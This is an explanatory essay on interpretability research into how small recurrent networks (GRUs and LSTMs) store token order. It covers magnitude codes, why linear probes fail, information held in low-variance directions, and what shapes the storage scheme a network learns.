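Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit works at 1,024 units, despite the separate subspaces, because the gates close in order. The formula can't reproduce a sharp change, but many units with different decay rates can together approximate one. They did not test this explanation. With a positive $\gamma$, the curve $g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$ still bends in only one direction, so no unit's scale can be 1 at the fifth of nine positions and 0 at all the others.

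The evidence for a magnitude code at 48 and 64 units is therefore the combination of results in the table, where the edit works and the methods that look for separate subspaces fail.

### Why a linear probe fails on the toy code

Csordás and colleagues found that linear probes fail on the small GRUs, but did not prove that the probes must fail. A short proof, which is not in their paper, shows that they must for the toy code.

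In the toy code, the state is determined by the total size of each token, such as 1.16 for D in the earlier example. A linear probe for the second position gives each token a score, which is a weighted sum of all these sizes plus a constant, and picks the token with the highest score. Take B's lead over A, meaning B's score minus A's, in four sequences:

| Sequence | Size of A | Size of B | For the right answer, B's lead must be |
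|---|---|---|---|
| C A | 0.4 | 0 | negative |
| C B | 0 | 0.4 | positive |
| B A | 0.4 | 1 | negative |
| A B | 1 | 0.4 | positive |

From C A to C B, the size of A falls by 0.4 and the size of B rises by 0.4. The lead must increase, so B's size must have a more positive weight than A's. From B A to A B, the size of A rises by 0.6 and the size of B falls by 0.6. The lead must increase here too, so A's size must have the more positive weight. These requirements contradict each other, so any linear probe gets at least one of the four sequences wrong.

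The same contradiction arises at every position after the first, in sequences of any length. A linear probe must therefore get at least one sequence wrong in every such group of four, so its accuracy at these positions is at most about 75% when the tokens are random.

A second argument shows which tokens a linear probe could find. Suppose a perfect probe existed. The task treats all 30 symbols alike, so relabelling them would give another perfect probe, and the average of all these probes would also be perfect. In the averaged probe, a token's score depends only on its own size, apart from a term that is the same for every token. The highest score must then go to either the largest token or the smallest. A sequence has at most nine tokens, so some symbols are always absent and have a size of zero, and a probe that picked the smallest would pick one of these. The averaged probe can therefore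 find the first token, which is the largest, but not a token of middling size.

The 75% limit rules out the strict code for some networks. Zhang and McCoy's linear probes read every position of their 256-unit copying GRU with at least 94% accuracy, so that GRU can't store its tokens in exactly the same directions. Neither can the 64-unit GRUs trained without feedback, where a linear probe recovers 89% of whole sequences. Low probe scores are weaker evidence for the magnitude code. One might expect a score of 0.01 from that code, but other codes could produce it too. The proof also doesn't cover the probe with an extra hidden layer, whose failure might be partly due to poor fitting.

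### Between shared and separate directions

The magnitude code is formally a tensor product representation in which all the role vectors lie on one line, so unbinding can't separate its items. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can remain accurate when the role vectors aren't fully independent, but roles on a single line are the extreme case of dependence.

Different decay rates move the roles off that line. Suppose a network stores each token in two groups of units, and sizes shrink by a factor of 0.4 per position in the first group and 0.8 in the second. After two tokens with vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$, the groups contain

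$$x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_1 + 0.8\,x_2$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $0.4\,x_2$, so a linear probe can now read the second token. The role vectors have become (1, 1) and (0.4, 0.8), which point in different directions.

Separating three tokens exactly in this way takes three groups with different rates, and separating nine takes nine groups. If each of 30 symbols has an independent direction, each group needs at least 30 units, so a GRU with 64 units has room for only two groups. The separation is also fragile when the rates are similar, because it relies on small differences between large numbers, and any noise in the state grows along with them.

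Shared and separate directions are thus two ends of a range. The magnitude edit gives every unit its own $\gamma$, which covers much of that range, so its success at 64 units doesn't establish that the roles lie exactly on one line. The gate plot is better evidence for that, because it shows the gates closing at about the same pace. A stricter edit would scale every unit by the same factor, chosen freely at each position.

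### A magnitude code with rotation in an LSTM

Researchers have made that stricter edit in an LSTM. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, looked for the magnitude code in a single LSTM with 128 units that Dager and colleagues had trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words. The network reads a word as a series of phonemes (speech sounds), from a set of 42, then produces them in the same order. It also repeats 97% of invented words that follow English sound patterns.

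Momeni and colleagues first measured how much each phoneme changed the state. The change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank with position. It stayed level in three untrained LSTMs of the same design, so the decline is a result of training. For the same phoneme, the direction of the change was similar at neighbouring positions and nearly at right angles at distant ones.

These measurements don't isolate what the final state retains of a phoneme. The change at each step includes any old content that the gates remove, and later gates can still shrink what the step added. Edits to the final state are more direct evidence. Momeni and colleagues replaced one phoneme at a time, using the formula from the GRU study, and compared this with a "spiral" version. In the spiral version, the size can only decline with position, and the phoneme's direction turns by a fixed angle at each step, with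 different angles for different pairs of dimensions. They also swapped subspaces, as in the GRU study. The table shows how often the LSTM produced the intended word:

| Edit | Real word to altered word | Altered word to real word | Real word to real word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap of one-position subspaces | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Swap of two-position subspaces | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Magnitude formula | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
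| Spiral | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The spiral version's advantage in the first column comes from its rotation. With a declining size and no rotation, accuracy was 0.64. The original formula was about as accurate as the spiral for the first few positions, but its accuracy fell sharply from the fourth onwards, where the sizes are too close together to mark position well. The spiral version also has fewer adjustable parameters. Adding the same rotation to the original formula lowered its accuracy slightly, from 0.65 to 0.62, which Momeni and colleagues attribute to the formula's linear term, which already makes the direction drift.

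The columns differ so much partly because the decoder is more accurate on familiar words. The altered words came from random substitutions, so many contain phoneme combinations that English doesn't use. When Momeni and colleagues excluded words with three-phoneme combinations absent from the training words, the spiral version's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.87. A decoder that favours known words may also correct an imprecise edit, so the near-perfect scores in the last column are weak evidence for either formula. For the same reason, the score of 0.00 for one-position swaps probably overstates how badly separate subspaces fit this network.

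Edits with no formula for position give the most informative comparison for the strict magnitude code. Accuracy was 0.77 with a free scaling vector for every position, and 0.64 with a single scaling vector multiplied by a free number for each position. The second edit puts all the roles on one line, so magnitude alone accounts for most, but not all, of the accuracy that any edit of this kind achieved. A linear change in size did as well as the original formula (0.66 against 0.65), so there is no evidence that the decline in this LSTM has to be exponential.

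Nearly all of this information is in the cell state. Editing the cell state alone worked almost as well as editing both vectors (0.89 against 0.90 for the most accurate edit on the easier set of words). Editing the hidden state $h_t$ alone never worked, so a study that looked only at $h_t$ would have missed this information.

Momeni and colleagues point out that these results come from one network of one size, trained on one language. They propose testing whether the angle between positions grows towards a right angle in larger networks, in which case the shared directions would gradually become separate.

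### Precision and order of access

Each token's contribution has to be large enough to survive rounding. Csordás and colleagues report that their GRUs learned the code easily even with 16-bit numbers, in a format where values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. In a unit with a value in that range and a factor of 0.4, the seventh token would contribute about 0.004 and the eighth only 0.0016, which rounding could erase. The GRUs nevertheless handled nine tokens. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many units store the same information, so their rounding errors partly cancel. A factor closer to 1 would also help, since at 0.7 the ninth token still has 6% of the first token's size. With ordinary 32-bit numbers and a factor of 0.4, the limit would be about 19 tokens. It is unclear how many tokens such a code can hold in practice.

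The code also fixes the order in which a network can retrieve its tokens. It suits a task that needs them from first to last or, with the sizes reversed, from last to first. To find the fifth token, the network has to remove the first four, whereas with separate subspaces it could read the fifth directly.

An early mistake affects everything after it. Suppose the toy model reads F D K and mistakenly outputs D first. It then subtracts D at full size, which leaves F at 1, D at −0.6 and K at 0.16. It outputs F next, subtracts only 0.4 of it, and outputs F again.

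Momeni and colleagues connect the code with the primacy gradient, an idea from psychological theories of memory for lists, in which people hold earlier items more strongly than later ones. These theories concern recall in order, which the repeat task also requires. Csordás and colleagues say it is unclear whether the code is useful in networks trained on more complex tasks.

### The dispute over the strong linear representation hypothesis

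Whether the small GRUs refute the strong linear representation hypothesis depends on what counts as linear. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah defines a representation as linear if features combine by addition and a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. He also considers requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise, but doesn't commit to this. Olah writes that if representations were not linear in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board" for many questions. Csordás and colleagues quote him to explain why their counterexample matters.

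The toy code has the first property because its state is a sum of token vectors. It lacks the second if the features are tokens, since a longer vector for D means that D came earlier, not that there is more of it. The code also lacks the third property because no linear function can reliably pick out the second token.

A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could treat "D in first position" and "D in second position" as separate features. Each would have a fixed vector, and the state would be the sum of the vectors for the features present. McCoy and colleagues describe this way of fitting items and positions into the hypothesis, but they think large language models are unlikely to work that way because the models would need a separate vector for every combination of item and position. In the magnitude code, the nine features for D also all point in the same direction, so a direction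 no longer identifies a single feature. The state is still a sum of feature vectors, but the hypothesis loses the claim that makes it useful to researchers, which is that they can find each feature by searching for its direction.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the feature hypothesis from a strong one. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. In the comments on the essay, he says that a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of directions with specific functions would be evidence against the strong form. He adds that people could save the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, and that they often do.

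No defender of the strong form seems to have replied directly to the GRU result. Other researchers have mainly used it to clarify the terms. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. They cite the GRU study as part of the discussion that led researchers to separate two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that a state is a sum of features. Their circles contradict only the first claim, because each circle still lies in its own subspace. The magnitude code is a more serious problem for a search based on subspaces, because its items share a subspace. A 2025 paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread still treats magnitude as a dimension that every feature has, so that a single feature corresponds to a ray.

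The result comes from GRUs with 48 and 64 units on one artificial task, and Csordás and colleagues found no such dependence on magnitude in their larger networks. They argue that large language models could face similar pressure, because these models represent far more features than they have dimensions, but they did not test any. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all neural networks, though, so the size of the networks matters less than whether the evidence for this counterexample holds. The weakest part of that evidence is the inference that no linear code exists because searches failed to find one. Linear probes for each position could test this further. If the code is strictly based on magnitude, they should read the first token well and stay below about 75% accuracy on all the others. Csordás and colleagues report only how often their probes recovered whole sequences.

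## Information in directions of low variance

Linear probes may have failed on the small GRUs for a reason unrelated to magnitude. Each token could have its own directions in the hidden state, as the strong linear representation hypothesis requires, but the state might vary so little along some of them that a probe doesn't learn to use them. The GRUs with 48 and 64 units would then not be counterexamples to the hypothesis. We should take this possibility seriously because the variance along a direction is a poor guide to how much a network relies on it.

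### Variance and effect on the output

Take an output $y = w \cdot h$, where $w$ contains the output layer's weights. Let $v_i$ be the principal components of the hidden state and $\lambda_i$ the variance along each. The components are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance of the output add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(w \cdot v_i)^2$$

Here are two components of an invented network:

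| Component | Variance of the state | Output weight, $w \cdot v_i$ | Contribution to output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |

Component 1 accounts for 99.99% of the variance in the hidden state, but component 2 accounts for 99% of the variance in the output. A plot of only the leading component would leave out component 2.

The formula covers only the output at the current step. A direction that has no effect on the current output may still change a later one through the recurrent weights. In the repeat task, the fifth token hardly affects the first output but fully determines the fifth output.

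### How gates shrink an item's variance

A token's write weight scales its contribution to the state, so the variance of that contribution is proportional to the square of the weight. If each write weight is 0.4 times the previous one and the candidates all vary equally, the second token's contribution has 0.16 of the first's variance, the fifth's has about 0.00066, and the ninth's has about 0.0000004.

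Gates can also produce low variance without small write weights. A unit that latches at 1 in 1% of texts and stays at −1 in the rest has a variance of about 0.04, compared with 1 for a unit that takes each value in half the texts. The rare value may still matter a great deal when it occurs.

### Rescaling the state

Whitening rescales the hidden state so that its variance is 1 in every direction:

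$$\tilde{h} = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \bar{h})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. In the two-unit network from the first section, the first token moves the state by 0.99 in either direction along its diagonal, while the second token moves it by only 0.14 along its own. After whitening, each token moves the state by 1.

Whitening the hidden state makes the right linear probe easier to find, but it doesn't make any new information linearly readable, because every linear probe on the whitened state corresponds to a linear probe on the original. Whether whitening helps depends on how the network stores the items that account for little of the state's variance.

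Suppose two tokens $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have the value 1 or −1. If each has its own unit, the state is $(x_1, 0.4x_2)$. Whitening turns this into $(x_1, x_2)$, and the second token is as easy to read as the first. If they share a unit, the state is $x_1 + 0.4x_2$, with four possible values:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Original state | Whitened state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.30 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
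| −1 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.56 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 | −1.30 |

Reading down the table, the second token alternates between 1 and −1. No single threshold can separate its two values, before or after whitening.

Real networks can fall between these cases, as in the earlier example of two groups of units with different decay rates. After two tokens, groups with factors as close as 0.40 and 0.42 hold

$$x_1 + 0.40\,x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_1 + 0.42\,x_2$$

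The difference between them is $0.02\,x_2$, so a linear probe can in principle read the second token without error. But the probe needs the smaller principal component, which has only about 1/14,000 of the variance of the larger one. Someone who looked only at the gates or the leading component would conclude that the tokens share a direction.

### Slow fitting and the small GRUs

Suppose we fit a linear probe by gradient descent on the squared error. Each step multiplies the remaining error in the probe's weight along component $i$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta$ is larger than $2/\lambda_1$, the fit along the largest component diverges, so the largest component sets the pace for all the others. The table assumes that each token has its own direction, that sizes shrink by a factor of 0.4 per position, and that $\eta = 1/\lambda_1$:

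| Position | Size | Variance, relative to the first | Weight the probe needs, relative to the first | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.026 | 6.3 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.00066 | 39 | about 1,060 |
| 9 | 0.00066 | 0.0000004 | about 1,500 | about 1.6 million |

In the example with factors of 0.40 and 0.42, halving the error takes about 9,500 steps. Optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, such as Adam, speed this up if a low-variance direction coincides with a single unit, but they help less if the direction mixes many units.

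A penalty on large weights has a similar effect, because reading a small item takes a large weight. With a penalty of 0.01 times the first token's variance, a least-squares probe keeps 99% of the weight needed to read the first token but only 6% of the weight needed to read the fifth. This may also explain why a strict penalty ruined one of Jiang's probes.

Least squares also has a closed-form solution, which gives the best weights without any training steps. With enough recorded states and numerical precision, it finds low-variance directions as reliably as any others. The linear probe that Csordás and colleagues used maps the hidden state to a score for every symbol at every position. The usual loss for such scores has no closed-form solution, so the result depends on the training.

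Several facts fit the idea that the probes missed a linear code of low variance. The gates of the 64-unit GRU close at about the same pace, but small differences between units would be enough to give later tokens separate directions of low variance. The probes may also have decoded some tokens correctly, since the score of 0.01 is for whole sequences. The million training sequences include nearly all the possible sequences of one, two or three tokens, so almost every test sequence has at least four. A probe could therefore decode the first three tokens perfectly and still score close to zero. The failure of the probe with an extra hidden layer adds little evidence against a low-variance code, because that probe is hard to fit for the same reason.

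The failed subspace swaps don't rule out such a code either. The search learns a rotation, which preserves right angles, so it can only separate positions whose directions are perpendicular. In the example with two groups, the directions are (1, 1) and (0.40, 0.42), which are almost parallel. A linear probe could read both tokens, but no swap of this kind could exchange one without changing the other.

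However, the same linear probe worked well on 64-unit GRUs trained without feedback and on GRUs with 1,024 units. Training the probe therefore works when the tokens have enough variance, but we can't tell from these results how well it works when they have very little.

Feedback provides more direct evidence. A GRU trained as a probe did far better when it received its own output, which is consistent with the earlier tokens masking the later ones. But removing the large tokens also raises the relative variance of the rest, so feedback should make the small tokens easier to learn under either code.

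The low-variance explanation therefore remains open. A whitened or closed-form probe for each position would test it. Accuracy well above the 75% limit for later tokens would rule out the strict magnitude code. If accuracy stayed below that limit with plenty of data, slow fitting would no longer be a good explanation.

The same doubt applies to the reversing GRU of Zhang and McCoy, where a trained probe often misread the first token. Their second probe, taken from the fitted tensor product formula, did no better. But it isn't an independent check, because they fitted the formula by minimising squared error over the whole state, which gives low-variance directions hardly any weight.

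### Gated networks that predict walks on a grid

Closed-form probes have worked well on gated networks in a different task. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) covers 60 LSTMs and GRUs with 16 to 256 units and one or two layers. The networks read up to the first eight moves of a 20-step random walk on a square grid and predict the next move. All walks start at the origin. In the three versions of the task, they return to the origin, end at one of two points four squares to either side of it, or return to it while avoiding four obstacles. The best prediction depends only on the walker's current position and the number of steps so far. Every network came within 0.3% of the lowest possible loss.

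The researchers fitted linear maps in both directions. Decoding is an ordinary linear probe for some quantity. Encoding predicts the hidden state from the quantity and shows how much of the state's variance the quantity explains. Decoding was nearly perfect in networks of moderate size, both for the walker's position and time and for the three numbers that determine the probabilities of the next move. Encoding gave a different picture:

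| Walk | State variance explained by the next-move numbers |
|---|---|
| Return to the origin | 91% |
| Two possible endpoints | 43% |
| Return past obstacles | 13% |

The output layer is linear, and these three numbers determine its scores, except for a constant added to all of them. The share of variance in the directions the output layer uses therefore can't be much higher than the figures in the table. In the networks trained on obstacles, at least about 85% of the variance has no direct effect on the current prediction.

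The remaining variance reflects position and time rather than noise, because the researchers averaged the states over all paths that reach the same square at the same time before fitting the encoding maps. A linear map from three coordinates based on position and time explained 48–79% of the total variance of these averaged states, depending on the network and the version of the walk. The rest must depend on position and time in a way this map can't capture.

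Storing more than the next prediction requires also helps a network make later predictions. With the obstacles in place, the walker has the same options at the origin as two squares to the left or right, but its later options differ. A network that kept only the next-move probabilities couldn't distinguish these three squares and would mispredict later moves. However, the study includes no interventions, so it doesn't establish how the networks use the extra variance.

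These results are the best evidence here from gated networks that the directions that produce an output can hold a minority of the variance. The three directions together hold 13%, far more than a fifth or ninth token would have in the earlier table, so the results don't show that the information is stored in directions with extremely low variance.

The choice of measure also matters when comparing networks. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* reports that its LSTMs and GRUs had very similar hidden states according to linear centred kernel alignment. This measure gives little weight to low-variance directions, so the networks could still differ in those directions.

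### Output weights that miss the leading components

In some networks without gates, the output layer makes almost no use of the largest components. Ichikawa and Kataoka (2021), in *Dynamical Mechanism of Sampling-Based Probabilistic Inference Under Probabilistic Population Codes*, trained recurrent networks with 300 units to combine two noisy cues about the same quantity. The output had to fluctuate so that its values over 80 steps followed the correct probability distribution. At each step the state moved a quarter of the way towards a newly computed value, as in a GRU with every update gate fixed at 0.25.

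The first two principal components of the state's fluctuations were nearly at right angles to the output weights. The third to fifth produced much of the output's variation, and their combined overlap with the output weights closely tracked the correct spread of the output. When the correct distribution was already narrow, narrowing it further made the state as a whole fluctuate more, even though the output had to fluctuate less. The network did this by turning the fluctuations away from the direction that the output layer uses.

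Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, explain when this separation arises, again in networks without gates. An output at any moment is

$$z = \rho\,\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$ and $\lVert h \rVert$ are the lengths of the output weights and the state, and $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The task fixes $z$. The state can't become very small, because the network has to remain stable when there is noise. The angle therefore has to compensate for the size of the output weights. For an output of 1 and a state of length 10, output weights of length 0.2 require $\rho = 0.5$, while weights of length 20 require $\rho = 0.005$. Schuessler and colleagues call the dynamics aligned in the first case and oblique in the second.

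They tested this with a task in which two outputs trace a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a signal at the start. With small output weights, the two leading components were enough to reconstruct the output with $R^2 = 0.99$, where 1 is a perfect fit. With large output weights, the same reconstruction gave $R^2 = 0.005$, and it took eight components to get above 0.9. The number of components that made up 90% of the state's variance hardly differed, at four and five. In the oblique network, the state turned the same way in the two leading components whether the output went clockwise or anticlockwise, and the two cases differed only in the low-variance components.

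The size of the initial output weights had the same effect across five tasks, with five networks for each setting. Schuessler and colleagues note that standard software starts with large output weights, so oblique dynamics may be common in networks that nobody designed to have them. They trained with noise, and without it large output weights could lead to other, unstable solutions. A GRU's gates affect its stability, so the result may differ in GRUs.

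The small directions of an oblique network carry the output, but the large components still sustain the activity that later outputs depend on. The researchers pushed the state once, either along the output weights or along the first component, and then let the network run. In the oblique network, a push along the output weights sent the output to about 80, but the network soon returned to its normal cycle. A push of the same size along the first component had a smaller immediate effect but permanently shifted the timing of the cycle. In the aligned network, both pushes had lasting effects.

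We should be careful about comparing pushes of equal size. Both had a length of 34, which is probably far more than the oblique network's state ever moves along its output weights without a push. Such a push measures how sensitive the network is to a direction. To find out how much the direction contributes in normal operation, we also need to know how far the state usually moves along it.

### Clamping a small component

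In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) avoid this problem by holding individual components at fixed values. Their networks control an agent that runs along a track and must stop in a reward zone. On half the trials nothing marks the zone, so the network must work out its position by adding up its speed over time. Hawes and Nolan analyse the recurrent connections as a single matrix, which suggests that the networks have no gates. They examined 162 models and describe one representative agent in detail.

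The first two components were enough to decode the agent's position and could also control its behaviour. Clamping both at their values for a place far from the reward zone kept the agent from stopping anywhere, and clamping them at their values for a place at or just before the zone made it stop everywhere.

Smaller components also mattered. The sixth explained only 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it reduced performance on unmarked trials by 93%. Individual units' activity stayed within its normal range, so the failure wasn't due to an unnatural state. Position remained easy to decode, so a probe for position would not have revealed the damage. Full performance required the first 15 components at the usual speeds and more than 35 at unfamiliar speeds.

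Of the results on variance here, this one shows most clearly that a small component can be essential. That component has a few per cent of the variance, though, rather than a thousandth.

### Variance in the connections

Smaller parts of the recurrent weight matrix also contribute to performance. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into parts of decreasing size, which Hawes and Nolan call modes. Rebuilding the matrix from the five largest modes gave more than 75% of the possible reward, but exceeding 99% required at least 224 modes, and stopping accurately at unfamiliar speeds required more than 128.

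The later modes correct errors in the network's estimate of the agent's position. When the agent's speed suddenly changed, the estimate in the first two modes was wrong for one step and recovered on the next. With only two modes left in the matrix, it didn't recover. With four, the error was smaller, but more than 224 modes were again needed to match the full network. Cutting the connections from the later modes to either of the first two quickly reduced the reward on unmarked trials to zero. These connections are individually weak, but together they keep the estimate accurate.

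Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022), seem to find the opposite, that a few dimensions are enough. They trained 20 ungated tanh networks, each with 100 units, for each of two tasks. The first task was to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, and the second was to produce a sine wave of a given frequency. When they rebuilt the weight matrices of two example networks from the largest parts, they needed 88 parts for the first task and 86 for the second.

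They then ranked directions by effect instead of size. At many states along the network's normal course, they found the direction whose removal from the weight matrix would change the next state most. They combined these directions to get what they call operative dimensions. About 15 of these were enough to keep the error to at most four times the original on the first task, and 29 were enough on the second.

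The variance in this comparison is that of the weights, not the hidden state. Krause and colleagues also tried directions ranked by the variance of the hidden-state activity, and again needed more of them than operative dimensions. More than 95% of the activity's variance lay in fewer than ten dimensions.

Adding parts in order of size also didn't improve performance steadily. In one network, a matrix with 60 parts worked well on a pair of trials, but adding the 61st made the network choose the same answer for both. The 61st part only slightly changed how the state moved near the start of a trial, but that was enough to send the state in the wrong direction.

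The two studies conflict less than their headline numbers suggest, because both needed most of the matrix when they ranked its parts by size. Hawes and Nolan might have needed far fewer than 224 if they had ranked the parts by effect, although their stricter standard and unfamiliar speeds would probably still have raised the number. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that operative dimensions reproduce a network's behaviour only near the states used to find them, so these dimensions may leave out the corrections needed under new conditions. It is also unclear whether GRUs and LSTMs have as few operative dimensions.

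Strong connections can even cause low variance. In *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (2026), Wan and Rosenbaum study a linear network without gates or training, in which one direction $u$ has much stronger connections than the rest. A constant input along $u$ leads to a state of

$$\frac{1}{1 - c}$$

times the input, where $c$ is the strength of the connection. With $c = -10$, the state is 11 times smaller than the input, and its variance is 121 times smaller. In a simulation with varying inputs, which also included weak random connections, the variance along $u$ was more than 132 times smaller than along a random direction. Of all the principal components, the smallest was the one closest to $u$.

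The opposite happens if the strong connection takes its input from one direction and sends its output along another at right angles. The variance along the output direction is then 100 times larger than along a random one. A strong connection can therefore either raise or lower the variance. In the first network, the direction with the least variance is the one the network suppresses most actively. That direction has a large influence on the dynamics but is a poor place to store information.

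### Traces that a network doesn't use

Low-variance directions can also contain nothing useful. Whitening raises their variance to 1 whatever its source, so it amplifies random fluctuations and rounding errors along with faint items. If there are fewer recorded states than units, a closed-form probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly. Testing the probe on new sequences guards against mistaking such a fit for stored information.

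A probe that passes this test may still have found leftover information that the network doesn't use. In the earlier example with a separate group of units for each position, slightly leaky gates left group 2 with 5% of the first token and 2% of the third. These traces have variances of 0.0025 and 0.0004 relative to a full write, and a whitened probe might read both. Both are redundant, because groups 1 and 3 hold the same tokens at close to full strength. A unit with an update gate of 0.9 retains 0.00001 of an item after five more steps. With 32-bit numbers, a probe could sometimes still detect that, but an output layer would need enormous weights to use it.

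This also limits what a successful whitened probe could prove about the small GRUs. In the example with factors of 0.40 and 0.42, the probe reads the second token from the difference between the groups, $0.02\,x_2$. The network might instead read it from their sum, $2x_1 + 0.82\,x_2$, by outputting the first token and subtracting it. The difference would then be a side effect of slightly uneven gates, and the network would still be using a magnitude code.

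An interchange intervention could distinguish these two possibilities. We would replace the difference between the groups with the difference from a sequence that has another second token, and leave their sum unchanged. If the output switches to the new token, the network uses the low-variance direction; if the output stays the same, the network reads the token from its size in the shared direction. The edit moves the state no further than the distance between the states for two real inputs, so an unnaturally large edit couldn't explain a change in the output.

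## What decides which storage scheme a network learns

The smallest GRUs, with 48 and 64 units, appear to use a magnitude code, while GRUs with 512 and 1,024 units give each position its own subspace. Width matters, perhaps because smaller networks have less room for separate subspaces, but comparison networks from the same study suggest that the way a network produces its output matters at least as much. Training also limits which schemes a network can use, because its gates must be able to learn them.

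### Room for separate positions

Csordás and colleagues explain the magnitude code by counting the directions each scheme needs. Storing positions separately takes one direction for every symbol at every position. They put the total at 300, although 30 symbols at nine positions make 270. The magnitude code needs only 30 directions, one per symbol. A state with 64 units can hold 30 perpendicular directions but not 270.

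Nine random tokens from a set of 30 carry about 44 bits. A network could store them in 45 units that each reliably held one of two values, so the amount of information isn't the obstacle.

The directions don't have to be perpendicular either. For example, if each position gets five units and each symbol is a pattern with two units at 1 or −1 and the other three at 0, there are 40 possible patterns. A linear probe that takes the dot product of the five units with each symbol's pattern would give the right symbol a score of 2 and every other symbol at most 1. Nine positions would take 45 units, so even the smallest GRU could store them completely separately, with three units left for keeping count.

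Crowding still causes interference between stored tokens. With 270 random directions in a state of $N$ units, the cosine between any two is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$. When a probe reads one of nine tokens, the other eight add an error of about $\sqrt{8/N}$ to a signal of 1. This error is 0.41 at 48 units, 0.35 at 64 and 0.18 at 256. Training can find better arrangements than random ones, but the pressure from crowding eases gradually as the state gets wider, with no sudden change at 270 units.

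### Feedback from the output

Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that received only a padding symbol during the output phase instead of their own previous output. The task, the training data and the widths were the same. The results differ sharply from those with feedback:

| Units | Linear probe, with feedback | Linear probe, without | One-position swap, with | One-position swap, without | Pair swap, with | Pair swap, without |
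|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The 64-unit GRUs without feedback solved the task perfectly, slightly better than those with feedback (0.97). A linear probe recovers most of their sequences, so a width of 64 doesn't force a network to use the magnitude code.

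The results at 128 units are even stronger evidence that width is not the sole cause. GRUs of this width without feedback keep every position in its own subspace, even though 128 is less than half the number of directions the counting argument requires. GRUs of the same width with feedback almost never pass the one-position test, although they have room for separate positions.

Whether overlapping storage works depends on the decoder. Feedback makes it workable by identifying the token that the network has to remove next. Without feedback, the network must keep track of what it has just output, or move to the next position in some other way.

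The same dependence on the decoder appears in research on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys how wide a layer must be for a decoder to recover its features. For example, two features that are rarely active and never negative can be stored in a single number as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that sets negative values to zero can recover $f_1$ from $h$ and $f_2$ from $-h$, except when both are active. Any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. More generally, a single linear map that must recover every combination needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once, while a decoder that searches for the combination with the fewest active features needs a width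 roughly proportional to that number. These results concern stored vectors, not recurrent networks, but they explain why the number of directions alone cannot determine how many units a GRU needs.

The 48-unit GRUs without feedback performed poorly, and none of the interventions worked well on them. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to too many directions for the size of the space. Their probes suggest that storage is only part of the problem, since a newly trained GRU with feedback recovered 92% of whole sequences from these states, compared with 77% for one without feedback. The output layer has the same weights at every step, so the network must also move each stored token to where that layer can read it. This may take space that the counting argument doesn't include.

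Two sentences in the study's appendices conflict with its table of results. According to one, 1,024 units is the smallest size at which one-position swaps work without feedback. According to the other, pair swaps work at every size.

In the table, the smallest size for one-position swaps is 128 units, and pair swaps succeed only 18% of the time at 48 units. The networks without feedback therefore show that the search for subspaces can succeed at 64 units, but they don't show whether it can at 48.

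Csordás and colleagues did not vary the number of symbols or the maximum length. If crowding determines which scheme a network learns, a 64-unit GRU with feedback should be able to store its positions separately on a task with ten symbols. If feedback is the main cause, the positions should still overlap.

### Inputs of different ages in a small state

A network processing a continuous stream must store new inputs while still holding old ones. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, study how inputs of different ages share a state that is too small for all of them. Their networks have no gates, so the results describe the pressures on a small state but not the solution a GRU would find.

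The task is to output each input after a delay of $k$ steps. In the simplest network, the state is $h_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t$, and an input that arrived $s$ steps ago lies along the direction $w_s = W_h^s W_x$. Each input therefore moves from one direction to the next at every step. At any moment the network needs $k + 1$ directions, one for the input due now and $k$ for those due later. Most of the experiments use two units, so a delay of two or more steps requires more directions than the state has dimensions.

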